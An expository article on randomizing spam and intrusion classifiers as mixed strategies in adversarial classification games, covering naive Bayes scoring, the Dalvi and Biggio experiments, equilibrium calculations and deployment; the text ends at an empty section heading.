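# Randomized classifiers as mixed strategies in adversarial classification games

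## Spam filtering as a game, and what it means to play it at random

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, which for a spam filter are spam and legitimate mail. A spam filter ordinarily applies one fixed rule, so the same email always gets the same verdict. A randomized classifier picks its rule at random from several candidates, either once or again for each message. Spammers can study the candidates, but they cannot know which one the filter will apply to their next message.

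The case for randomizing comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. A player whose choice an opponent can predict often does worse than one who chooses at random with the right probabilities. From 2006 on, researchers proposed applying this idea to spam filters and intrusion detectors, and later to image classifiers. A randomized filter does worse on ordinary mail than the best single rule, because some of the rules it chooses among are worse, and much of the research is about whether the gain against an adversary outweighs that loss.

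### How a linear filter scores a message

Most of the filters in this literature are linear. A linear filter checks a message for a list of features, typically particular words, each with a numerical weight. It adds up the weights of the features it finds and compares the total with a threshold. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter still in use, is an example. Each of its rules tests for one trait, such as numbers mixed into the sender's name, and has a positive or negative score. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program declares a message spam if the scores of the matching rules add up to the threshold or more. The default threshold is 5, which the developers regard as quite aggressive; they advise internet providers to set it at 8 or 10.

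The weights can also come from data. The classic method is naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and "naively" treats the words as independent of one another within each class. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the resulting score as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

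where $X_i$ is the $i$-th feature. The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam, and every later term is the weight of one feature. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds $\log 4$, about 1.4, to the score. A word four times as common in legitimate mail takes the same amount off.

The filter errs when it blocks a legitimate message (a false positive) or lets a spam message through (a false negative). Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

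Evasion means altering a malicious input so that the classifier labels it legitimate. The simplest way to evade a linear filter is to append words with strongly negative weights until the message's total drops below the threshold. Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes, using filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers and tuned to a false positive rate of 10%. A spammer with no access to the naive Bayes filter, who only compared word frequencies in newswire articles and public spam archives, needed 112 added words to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed 59 words after about 3,100 tests and 29 after about 62,000. Testing helps because the filter's rule stays the same between the tests and the real campaign. The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter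 often.

### The game of Dalvi and colleagues

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had by then turned this contest into a formal game. An adversarial classification game has a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who chooses how to alter malicious inputs, and each has a payoff of their own. In this version the attacker can alter spam but cannot touch legitimate mail. If the spammer starts from message $x$ and sends $a(x)$, the payoff on that message is

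$$U_A - W(x, a(x))$$

where $U_A$ is the gain, which depends on whether the message gets through, and $W$ is the cost of the alteration. In the experiments a delivered spam message earned the spammer 20 units and a blocked one nothing. In the simplest scenario each added word cost one unit, so it was worth adding up to about 20 words and no more. The cost term stands for something real: a spam message that someone has rewritten beyond recognition no longer sells anything.

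The defender gained 1 unit for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each missed spam message, but lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked legitimate message, depending on the run. With a penalty of 10, blocking a message has a higher expected payoff than passing it only if the message is more than $(1+10)/(1+1) = 5.5$ times as likely to be spam as legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is about 500.

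The moves come in this order. The defender trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail, as though no one were going to react to it. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, then works out for each blocked message the cheapest set of changes that would bring its score under the threshold, and makes the changes if they cost less than the gain. Finding that cheapest set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but rounding the weights makes it quick to solve approximately. Finally the defender, who knows the spammer's procedure, replaces the filter with one that is optimal against it. The new filter estimates how likely a spammer is to have sent a given message $x'$ by summing over all the originals that the spammer would have turned into it:

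$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,a(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A message that scores just below the old threshold can therefore still look suspicious if it is the easiest disguise for many typical spam messages.

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that gives a player the best outcome against a given strategy of the other. The spammer's move is a best response to the first filter, and the defender's second filter is a best response to that move. Dalvi and colleagues did not go on to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, though they proved that one exists in a special case where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. Computing that equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which nobody has. Outside the special case, the number of strategies becomes unmanageable. Five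 yes-or-no features allow 32 different messages and so $2^{32}$, over four billion, ways of labelling them, and a real filter has thousands of features. Dalvi and colleagues also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic for spammers.

They tested the one-step version on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for a false positive was 10.

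| What the spammer does | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the adversary-aware filter completely reversed this effect. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, with no false positives in the two word-adding scenarios and 1 in the synonym scenario, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the drop in false positives to the spammer's behaviour. A spammer is unlikely to send obvious spam unaltered, so an unaltered message that looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

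That inference is also the method's weak point. The second filter is optimal against a spammer who does exactly what the model predicts. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) notes that if the attacker alters nothing, the second filter misclassifies some messages that the original would have caught. Lowd and Meek had similarly objected that the method assumes a spammer who knows everything about the old filter and nothing about the adjustment. The adversary-aware filter is still a fixed rule, so a spammer who learns of it can respond to it.

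Dalvi and colleagues simulated the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the latest filter's verdicts and attacked that model, and then the defender adapted again. In the word-adding scenario, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's payoff alternated between two values. This happened because words the spammer used heavily in one round came to look like signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them in the next round. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. Play would look like this if the game had no stable pair of fixed strategies, but the simulation doesn't prove that there is none, because the spammer's way of learning was a simplification.

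### Two filters and a weighted coin

A small invented game shows why the defender and the spammer can keep changing their fixed choices in response to each other, and how randomizing stops this. Suppose the defender has two filters, A and B, and the spammer can disguise a message to get past one or the other. Each entry in the payoff table is the share of disguised spam that a filter misses.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
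|---|---|---|
| Disguised against A | 90% | 30% |
| Disguised against B | 10% | 90% |

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as "use A". No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender uses A, the spammer disguises messages to evade A and gets 90% of them through. The defender then does better by switching to B, which lets only 30% through. The spammer changes the disguise to evade B and gets 90% through again, so the defender returns to A. A spammer who knows which single filter the defender uses gets 90% of messages through, whether it is A or B.

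A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the choices, from which the player draws one. Let the defender use A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. The expected miss rates are

$$\text{disguised against A:}\quad 0.9p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.6p$$

$$\text{disguised against B:}\quad 0.1p+0.9(1-p)=0.9-0.8p$$

The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, and the spammer will pick whichever is higher. The defender therefore does best where they are equal:

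$$0.3+0.6p=0.9-0.8p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{0.6}{1.4}=\tfrac{3}{7}$$

At $p=3/7$ both expressions equal $39/70$, or about 56%. The miss rate stays at 56% whether the spammer chooses one disguise or alternates between them. Setting $p=1/2$ would be worse for the defender, because the spammer would disguise against A and get 60% of the spam through.

The same calculation from the other side gives the spammer's best mixture. If the spammer disguises against A with probability $q$, filter A misses $0.1+0.8q$ and filter B misses $0.9-0.6q$. These are equal at $q=4/7$, where both miss rates are again $39/70$. With the defender at $3/7$ and the spammer at $4/7$, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Mixing is not always necessary. If B missed less than A under both disguises, the defender would run only B, and some richer games also have an equilibrium in which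 both players use pure strategies.

A Nash equilibrium treats the two choices as simultaneous, but a filter is usually in place before the spammer writes the message. The Stackelberg equilibrium fits this order of play, since the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker, knowing that strategy, responds as well as possible. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) gives the standard formal version, in which the first player picks a probability distribution over pure strategies and the second player breaks ties between equally good responses in the first player's favor. A defender who commits to a single filter misses 90% of the disguised spam, and one who commits to the 3/7 mixture misses 56%. Dalvi's defender moves first but is not a Stackelberg player, because the defender chooses the first filter without anticipating the attacker's response.

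The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are the same in the two-filter game because it is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) presents the classical minimax theorem as showing that, in any two-player zero-sum game, committing beforehand to the best mixed strategy neither hurts nor helps. Dalvi's game is not zero-sum. Adding words lowers the spammer's payoff without benefiting the defender, and blocking a legitimate message hurts the defender but doesn't affect the spammer. In such games, the two equilibria can differ.

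The mixture has a cost on mail that nobody has disguised. Suppose that A misses 1% of undisguised spam and B misses 3%, and that they block equally little legitimate mail. The mixture then misses

$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 1\%+\tfrac{4}{7}\times 3\%=\tfrac{15}{7}\%\approx 2.1\%$$

against 1% for A alone. The difference, about 1.1 percentage points, is the price of randomizing: the accuracy on unattacked mail that the defender loses by using the mixture and not the best single classifier. Whether it is worth paying depends on how much spam comes in disguise. The mixture saves about 34 points on disguised spam and loses 1.1 on the rest, so it misses less in total than A alone as soon as more than one spam message in 31 is disguised.

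Those figures make randomizing look better than it is, because the two filters fail on such different disguises. If the disguise against A also fooled B 90% of the time, no choice of $p$ would bring the miss rate below 90%, and the defender would accept the drawbacks of randomizing for nothing.

### What has to stay secret

The defender can implement the 3/7 by secretly drawing one filter and keeping it, or by drawing again for each message. The two methods are equivalent for a single message but differ when the spammer makes repeated attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) works out the difference for image classifiers, and the argument applies generally. If a classifier that draws again each time labels an input correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which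 shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows unless $p=1$. With one fixed draw, the same input always gets the same label, so a message that failed once will fail every time it is resent.

If the filter is drawn afresh for each copy of a spam message that A passes and B blocks, each copy gets through with probability 3/7, and at least one of five gets through with probability $1-(4/7)^5$, about 94%. If a single draw covers all five copies, there is a 43% chance that all of them get through and a 57% chance that none does. Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on small photographs. The accuracy of a defence that adds random noise fell as the attacker resubmitted the same image, while a version with the noise held fixed stayed level. Their attacker needs only one success and loses nothing by failing. But a spammer who earns by volume cares about the share of copies delivered, which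 averages 3/7 either way.

A single draw protects only while the spammer cannot tell which filter it picked. The spammer can find out by sending a batch of test messages disguised against A, since A lets 90% of them through and B only 30%. After that, the spammer faces one known filter and is back at a 90% success rate. Drawing a filter afresh for each message prevents this because there is no fixed choice to discover. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) makes the related point that an intruder who has found a gap in a randomized detector will still set off the alarm from time to time and so cannot avoid detection indefinitely. This helps more against intruders, whom one alarm may expose, than against spammers, who lose almost nothing when a message is blocked.

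The 56% figure requires the defender to hide the draw, but not the probabilities. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) describes a set-up in which the first player announces the probabilities and then draws an action, and the second player responds without seeing the draw. The calculation above made the same assumption, so the spammer may know that $p=3/7$ but cannot benefit from it. If the spammer could see the draw before choosing a disguise, 90% would get through under either filter, and randomizing would not help. Hiding the probabilities as well does no harm, but relying on their secrecy is risky. A defender who runs A nine times in ten, to avoid some of the drawbacks of randomizing, lets through 84% of the disguised spam once the spammer guesses this.

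Spammers can learn about a filter by sending it test messages. Lowd and Meek briefly considered a filter that deliberately gives inconsistent answers, but thought it ineffective in general because a spammer can send more test messages and average out the noise. This is a good objection to a filter that adds noise to a single underlying rule, since averaging the answers reveals the rule. The objection is weaker against an equilibrium mixture. Averaging then recovers only the probabilities, which the defender already assumes are public, and the spammer still doesn't know which classifier the filter will draw next.

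### The suggestion of 2006

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed randomizing a classifier's decision boundary in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a survey of attacks on learning systems and possible defences. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which sorts network traffic into normal activity and intrusions. They distinguished causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave the training alone and look for inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong. A spammer evading a filter is making an exploratory attack. They also distinguished targeted attacks, where the attacker needs one or a few particular inputs to be misclassified, from indiscriminate attacks, where any misclassification will do.

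They proposed randomization as a defense against targeted attacks. Such an attack depends on how the classifier labels one point or a handful of points, so a small shift in the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects, can easily reverse the outcome. Their argument concerned causative attacks, in which an attacker feeds the system misleading training data to push the boundary past the target. They argued that this takes more work if the boundary's position is partly random and the attacker gets only imperfect feedback about it.

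Another part of the same paper gives an idea of how much. In its model, the detector accepts everything within a fixed distance of the average of past traffic and retrains on whatever it accepts, while the attacker plants points at the edge to drag the average along. Moving the average by $D$ times that distance takes at least $e^{D-1}$ planted points. Barreno and colleagues did not connect this result with randomization, but it suggests why an uncertain attacker could need many more points. In this model, each extra unit of distance added as a safety margin multiplies the minimum number by about 2.7. They gave no separate argument for exploratory attacks. Their summary of defences only lists randomization as an option against targeted ones, which include a spammer trying to deliver one particular message.

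They ran no experiment on any of this and called their discussion of defences speculative. In 2010 they returned to the idea and described a classifier that outputs a probability of blocking each input instead of a yes or no. They wrote that this would make an attacker's test messages less informative, but that the attacker could in principle still get the same information with more work. By then they thought the approach was likely to suit only a small number of scenarios.

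Barreno and colleagues noted a drawback in 2006: randomization also raises the classifier's base error rate, the rate of errors it makes when nobody is attacking. In the two-filter game that increase is the 1.1 points, and we can calculate exactly how much to randomize. For a real filter nobody had a table of miss rates, and Barreno and colleagues left the right amount of randomization as an open problem. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) knew of no earlier attempt to follow up the suggestion. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, they gave it a first test by having SpamAssassin draw one of 100 sets of weights.

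## Drawing one of 100 SpamAssassin weightings at random

Before testing the random draw, Biggio and colleagues argued that it should work. They used a single round of Dalvi and colleagues' game, in which the defender trains a filter and the spammer responds to it. They compared a spammer who knows which filter the defender is running with one who knows only the possible filters and the probability of each.

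Suppose a delivered message is worth $G$ to the spammer, a blocked one is worth nothing, and an alteration costs $W$. A spammer who knows the filter earns $G-W$ from an alteration that gets through and loses $W$ on one that fails. A spammer who knows only the probabilities has to judge each alteration by its expected payoff,

$$P\,G-W$$

where $P$ is the probability that the drawn filter lets the altered message through. For an alteration that would in fact succeed, this estimate is too low by $(1-P)G$. For one that would fail, it is too high by $PG$. So the spammer gives up on some messages that an alteration would have got through, and pays for some alterations that don't work. Biggio and colleagues also describe a stranger mistake, in which the drawn filter would have passed a message untouched but blocks it after the spammer alters it.

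In this model, hiding the draw never lets more spam through. A spammer who can't see the draw will choose a disguise only if it costs no more than $PG$, which is at most $G$. If that disguise beats the filter drawn, it would also have been worth making had the spammer known which filter was running, so the spammer would have got past that filter anyway.

Biggio and colleagues argue that randomization still helps when spammers don't know the filter exactly, as real spammers never do, because more randomness makes their estimates worse. They add that too much randomness would bring poor classifiers into the draw and cancel the benefit.

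A larger gap in the argument is that it compares a random draw hidden from the spammer with one the spammer can see. A defender who decided against randomizing would instead run the best single filter available. Whether the hidden draw beats that filter is a separate question, as the example from Biggio and colleagues shows.

### One message and two boundaries

The example has one spam message and two filters, one lenient and one strict, which the defender uses with equal probability. An alteration that costs the spammer 3 gets the message past the lenient filter only, and one that costs 6 gets it past both. A delivered message is worth 5 to the spammer. The table shows what the spammer earns.

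| | Lenient filter, known | Strict filter, known | Hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alter at a cost of 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Alter at a cost of 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the spammer doesn't know which filter the defender drew, it does best to send the message unaltered, and both filters block it. If the defender drew the lenient filter and the spammer knew, the spammer would alter the message and earn 2.

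The hidden draw does deter this spammer, but so would the strict filter on its own, since getting past it costs 6 and pays only 5. Mixing in the lenient filter stops no additional spam. It is worthwhile only if the strict filter blocks more legitimate mail, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose the strict filter blocks 1% of legitimate messages and the lenient one 0.2%. The equal mixture then blocks 0.6% and deters the spammer just as well. The defender can go further and use the lenient filter with any probability $r$ for which the cheaper alteration loses money:

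$$5r-3<0\quad\Rightarrow\quad r<0.6$$

With $r$ just under 0.6, the mixture blocks about 0.52% of legitimate mail. In examples like this, the lenient filter's share can be almost as high as the cost of evading that filter divided by the gain from delivery.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the cheaper alteration cost 2, the spammer would expect to earn $2.5-2=0.5$ from it and would try it. The message would then get through half the time, whereas the strict filter alone would always block it. The defender would have to lower $r$ below 0.4 to deter this spammer. If a delivered message were worth more than 6, the spammer in the original example would make the alteration that beats both filters, and neither the mixture nor the strict filter would stop the message. Real spam messages differ in how much alteration they need, so no single mixture deters all of them.

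Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) write in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker has to make more changes to get the same expected share of attacks past a randomized classifier as past a known one. In the example, a spammer who wants to be sure of delivery needs an alteration costing 6, even when the defender happens to be running the lenient filter, which an alteration costing 3 would have beaten.

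### The experiment

Designers can keep a spammer unsure of a filter's exact decision rule in several ways, such as training the filter on secret data or starting a neural network from random weights. Biggio and colleagues chose SpamAssassin because anyone who runs it can change the weight of each rule.

Biggio and colleagues used mail from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. They ran SpamAssassin with all 619 of its rules and trained its built-in naive Bayes component on the first 10,000 messages. To produce each of the 100 weightings, they drew 1,000 messages at random from the next 10,000, allowing repeats, and trained a linear support vector machine on the rule scores of those messages. A support vector machine looks for the weights that separate two classes by the widest margin. They set it to treat a blocked legitimate message as 100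 times as bad as a missed spam message. They chose samples of 1,000 as a compromise between keeping the spammer uncertain and sorting mail well. They tested the results on the remaining 55,419 messages.

The defender used each weighting with a probability of 1%. The spammer knew all 100 weightings, their probabilities, the decision threshold, and the score that each rule gave to each spam message.

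Rewriting thousands of emails to avoid particular rules was not feasible, so Biggio and colleagues simulated the effect. Their spammer could lower the score of any rule on any message. The spammer gained 5 for a delivered message and lost an amount equal to the reduction in the rule's default score. This loss is the same whatever weighting the defender has drawn. For example, cancelling a rule that adds 1 point by default loses the spammer 1, whether the drawn weighting multiplies that point by 4 or by a half. A spammer who knows the weighting can therefore target the rules with large multipliers, while one who doesn't has to look for rules that have large multipliers in many of the 100 weightings.

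| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Defender's payoff, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default SpamAssassin | Alters nothing | 9.78% | 0.15% | 0.65 |
| One of the 100 weightings | Alters nothing | 0.97% | 0.69% | 0.28 |
| One of the 100 weightings | Alters, knowing which one | 19.55% | 0.69% | −0.09 |
| One of the 100 weightings | Alters, knowing only the probabilities | 11.21% | 0.69% | 0.08 |

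The attack raises the miss rate by 18.6 points when the spammer knows the weighting and by 10.2 points when the spammer knows only the probabilities. Hiding which weighting was drawn therefore prevents about 45% of the increase. The share of legitimate mail blocked stays at 0.69% because the spammer cannot alter legitimate mail and the defender never retrains.

The payoffs in the last column differ from the published ones. The defender gained 1 for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each missed spam message and 100 for each blocked legitimate one. Biggio and colleagues printed payoffs of 1.67, 1.30 and 1.46 for the three lower rows, which cannot be right, because no message pays more than 1. The error rates imply a payoff of

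$$1-2\,\mathrm{FN}-101\,\mathrm{FP}$$

where FN and FP are missed spam and blocked legitimate mail as shares of all test messages. For the default filter this gives 0.65, the same as the printed figure. The printed payoffs for the spammer also fit this reading of the error rates. They equal 5 times the share of missed spam, apparently without any deduction for the cost of the alterations.

The reading matters because two-thirds of the collection is spam. If the test messages had the same mix, the hidden draw missed about 17% of the spam and blocked about one in 50 legitimate messages. Default SpamAssassin blocked about one in 220. Its developers aim for roughly one in 2,500, according to the score file that comes with the program.

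Biggio and colleagues consider their results pessimistic for the defender. Their spammer knew the exact probability of each filter, which a real spammer could only estimate. They also worked out the spammer's best alterations using the test messages. Their spammer could lower any score at will, which is harder to do with a real email.

Other assumptions could change the result in either direction. They reported results only for a gain of 5. As in the two-filter example, a spammer with enough to gain would avoid enough rules to get past all 100 weightings, and hiding the draw would then achieve nothing. They also guessed the costs, because they lacked better information about how hard each rule is to avoid. And the spammer never sent test messages, which could reveal the weighting if the defender drew it once and kept it.

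In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli classed randomization as security by obscurity, meaning defences that work by hiding information from the attacker. That label is a little unfair to the 2008 experiment, in which the spammer knew everything except which weighting was drawn. They also wrote that it was still an open question how much harder randomization makes it for an attacker to learn a good copy of a classifier by testing it.

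### The missing comparisons

Biggio and colleagues included default SpamAssassin only for reference and did not attack it. Under their chosen payoffs, it scores 0.65 on unaltered mail, against 0.28 for the 100 weightings, because it blocks much less legitimate mail. An attack would have to raise its misses from 9.78% to about 38% of all mail, more than half of the spam, to reduce its payoff to the hidden draw's 0.08. This could happen, because the spammer is assumed to lose 1 for each point by which a message's default total is lowered, so almost any spam message scoring between 5 and 10 would be worth altering. But Biggio and colleagues did not report how many messages fell in that range. The comparison also depends on the penalty for a false positive. With a penalty of 10 and the same error rates, the hidden draw would have the higher payoff once the default filter missed about 14% of all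 mail.

They also didn't test a single support vector machine trained on all 10,000 messages. Each of the 100 was trained on only 1,000, and a filter with more data would probably have made fewer mistakes on unaltered mail. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by randomizing. This is a serious omission, since later work on switching between two classifiers found that running the more accurate one alone tends to be better against broad attacks.

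In the published figures, the miss rate against a spammer who knows the weighting averages 19.55% across the 100 weightings, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points. If these rates follow a bell curve, the lowest should be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or roughly 13%. The hidden draw missed 11.21%, so it probably did slightly better than even the weighting that was hardest to evade. A filter trained on all the data might have closed that gap or widened it.

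Drawing every weighting with equal probability was another untested choice. The 100 weightings varied widely in quality, with miss rates on unaltered mail that averaged 0.97% with a standard deviation of 0.81 percentage points. Leaving out the worst ones would reduce the misses added by randomizing, but leaving out too many would make the draw easier to guess. Biggio and colleagues mention this trade-off but did not look for the best mixture, so how much to randomize remained an open question, as it had been when Barreno and colleagues raised it in 2006.

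The defender could also have run all 100 weightings on every message and followed the majority. If a disguise gets past 40 of the 100, the random draw lets it through 40% of the time, while the vote always blocks it. If it gets past 60, the draw lets it through 60% of the time and the vote lets it through every time. Which method is better depends on how easily a spammer can fool a majority. Biggio and colleagues had what they needed to test this, but they did not report results for a vote.

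### Drawing one weighting or averaging them all

Bagging, a standard technique, trains many classifiers on random samples of the same data and then combines them. A related technique, the random subspace method, trains each classifier on a random selection of the features. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether combining classifiers trained in these ways makes the weights of a linear filter more uniform, and whether that makes the filter harder to evade.

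Uniform weights help because a spammer then has to change more words. Suppose a message has ten suspicious words whose weights add up to 10, and the filter's threshold is 5.5. If one word has a weight of 5.5 and the other nine have 0.5 each, removing the heavy word brings the total down to 4.5, and the message gets through. If all ten have a weight of 1, the spammer has to remove five.

Averaging uses randomness only in training. The average of 100 linear filters is itself a linear filter, whose weight for each feature is the mean of the 100 weights:

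$$\bar w_i=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}w_{ij}$$

This filter always gives the same message the same score, so the defender has no random draw to hide. If it resists evasion, that is because each change helps the spammer only a little, even if the spammer knows every weight. Drawing a filter at random leaves each filter's weights just as uneven and relies on the spammer not knowing which words have large weights in the filter drawn.

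Neither drawing a weighting at random nor averaging the weightings is always better. Suppose a spam message contains two suspicious words. One weighting gives the first word 6 points and the second 2, and the other does the reverse, so the message scores 8 under both. If the spammer removes one word, the message scores 2 or 6 with equal probability under a random draw, and always 4 under the averaged filter. With a threshold of either 3 or 5, the message gets past the random draw half the time. The averaged filter always catches it with a threshold of 3 but never with a threshold of 5.

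### How people respond to an inconsistent filter

The simulated spammer of 2008 calculated the best alteration without feedback, whereas the participants in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) learned about the filter by trying to get past it. Ke and colleagues recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rewrite spam and phishing messages. Each participant had 20 attempts per message and saw after each one whether the filter had blocked it. Blocked attempts scored nothing, and those that got through scored more the closer they stayed to the original. Higher scores earned participants more money. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words as features. For about half of the tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed its classification at random 10% of the time.

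Participants scored 26.87 on average against the consistent filter and 20.29 against the noisy one. The consistent filter blocked 77% of attempts and the noisy one 82%. The effect on participants' skill was probably larger than this difference, because random reversals also let through messages that the filter would otherwise have blocked. If participants had written equally good disguises in both conditions, the noisy filter would have blocked only about 72%. Since it blocked 82%, the share of attempts good enough to pass without noise must have fallen from 23% to about 10%.

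A reversed verdict also raised by more than twentyfold the odds that the filter would block the next attempt, and each earlier reversal raised the odds of a block on any later attempt by about half. Most attempts were bad disguises, so most reversals let a bad disguise through, and participants may then have built on it. They also made fewer edits per attempt against the noisy filter, about 46 compared with 48. That fits the prediction that uncertain attackers become too cautious, though the difference is small.

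These were not professional spammers, and 20 attempts are too few to average out the noise. Randomizing by reversing one verdict in ten would also sharply reduce the filter's accuracy, from about 91% to about 83%, and block a tenth of the legitimate mail it had classified correctly. Drawing among 100 reasonable weightings is less crude, because they tend to agree on messages that are clearly legitimate or clearly spam.

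### A patent from 2003 and the question of deployment

*Wild Patterns* credits the 2008 experiment with first proposing to randomize a classifier's output, but Microsoft had applied for a patent on the idea in June 2003. The European version, Goodman, Rounthwaite and Platt's *Obfuscation of a spam filter* (2004), describes two designs. One adds a random number to a message's score before comparing it with the threshold. The number is small enough to change the verdict only on borderline messages, since users would be upset if obvious spam arrived or obviously good mail disappeared. The other design trains several filters on different parts of the data and selects among them, possibly at random, which is close to what Biggio and colleagues tested in 2008.

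Goodman and his co-inventors anticipated Lowd and Meek's objection that a spammer can average out fresh noise. They therefore proposed tying the number to something that the spammer cannot easily vary or predict:

- **The time.** The number changes every few minutes or hours. A message that passes a test may no longer pass when the spammer sends out millions of copies.
- **The recipient.** Each user or domain has its own number, so a spammer may find a message that reaches the spammer's own test account and few others.
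- **The content.** The program calculates the number from the text, in such a way that a small edit can change the score a lot. A spammer might respond by adding harmless words such as "the" and averaging the results, so the inventors suggest calculating it only from the features that contribute most to the score.

Tying the number to the recipient partly solves the problem of whether to draw once or again for each message. Resending a message to the same person gains the spammer nothing, because that person's number hasn't changed, and a test account reveals only its own number. A spammer with many test accounts could still estimate what share of users a message would reach, but not which users. The patent contains no experiment and no game, so it gives no guidance on how large the random number should be. The American version is Goodman, Platt and Rounthwaite's *Obfuscation of spam filter*,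 granted in April 2009.

No company or open-source project appears to have documented a working spam filter that draws its decision rule at random. A patent shows only that Microsoft considered the idea. SpamAssassin lets administrators and individual users change its scoring settings (according to Ubuntu's manual page), so an administrator could set up a random draw by hand.

Google's published accounts of Gmail describe other ways to make its filter hard to study. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find wrongly blocked mail, but would also help spammers who test their messages. Putting Google's spam scores in message headers would help those spammers too. *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016) recommends releasing several changes to a defence at once, so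 that attackers cannot easily work out what changed.

Malware detection seems to have been in a similar position. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Klein (2015) argued that attackers benefit from knowing that a detector hasn't changed and that every target runs the same one. He proposed varying the training data, the features or the learning algorithm, but noted that vendors had not widely adopted such a defence because of its logistics, cost and perceived risk.

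## Switching between filters trained on different features

The 100 SpamAssassin weightings all used the same 619 rules, so a spammer who avoided one rule could lower a message's score under many of them at once. In *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, a collection of papers from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Colbaugh and Glass (2012) proposed switching between filters that use different features. Words that a spammer adds to fool one filter don't change the message's score under another filter that ignores those words.

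The defender randomly divides the features into subsets, which may overlap, and trains one filter on each subset. The defender then switches between the filters at random as mail comes in. This is practical because the features of spam are highly redundant. In Colbaugh and Glass's email collection, a naive Bayes filter classified about 97% of the training messages correctly whether it used 100,000 features or 5.

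### Why each filter gets an equal share

Colbaugh and Glass modelled the switching as a repeated game in which the defender knows which filter is active and the attackers try to work it out from the filter's verdicts. They concluded that whenever a switch is possible, the defender should choose among all the filters with equal probability. The choice should not depend on the current filter or on what the attackers are doing, because they could exploit any such pattern.

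The theorem requires that each filter work well before attackers have adapted to it, and that the attackers be good enough at reverse-engineering to cause a large drop in any filter's accuracy. It doesn't require the filters to be equally good. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, gave a looser version, in which uniform switching is optimal if either the attackers adapt well or the filters are equally good, and remains nearly optimal as those conditions weaken.

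Colbaugh and Glass explain that the defender uses a worse filter as often as a better one because favouring the most accurate filter would give attackers more opportunities to study it, making it less effective than the others.

A small calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose one filter catches 98% of undisguised spam and another catches 95%. A disguise aimed at either filter cuts its catch rate to 20% and leaves the other's unchanged. If the defender uses the better filter with probability $p$, the overall catch rates are

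$$\text{disguised against the better filter:}\quad 0.20p+0.95(1-p)$$

$$\text{disguised against the other:}\quad 0.98p+0.20(1-p)$$

These are equal at $p=75/153$, or about 49%. The better filter gets slightly less than half because the spammer has more to gain by defeating it. If weaker disguises cut the catch rate only to 80%, the better filter's share would be about 45%. An even split is therefore close to optimal against strong attacks, even when the filters differ somewhat in quality.

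### Tests on spam and network intrusions

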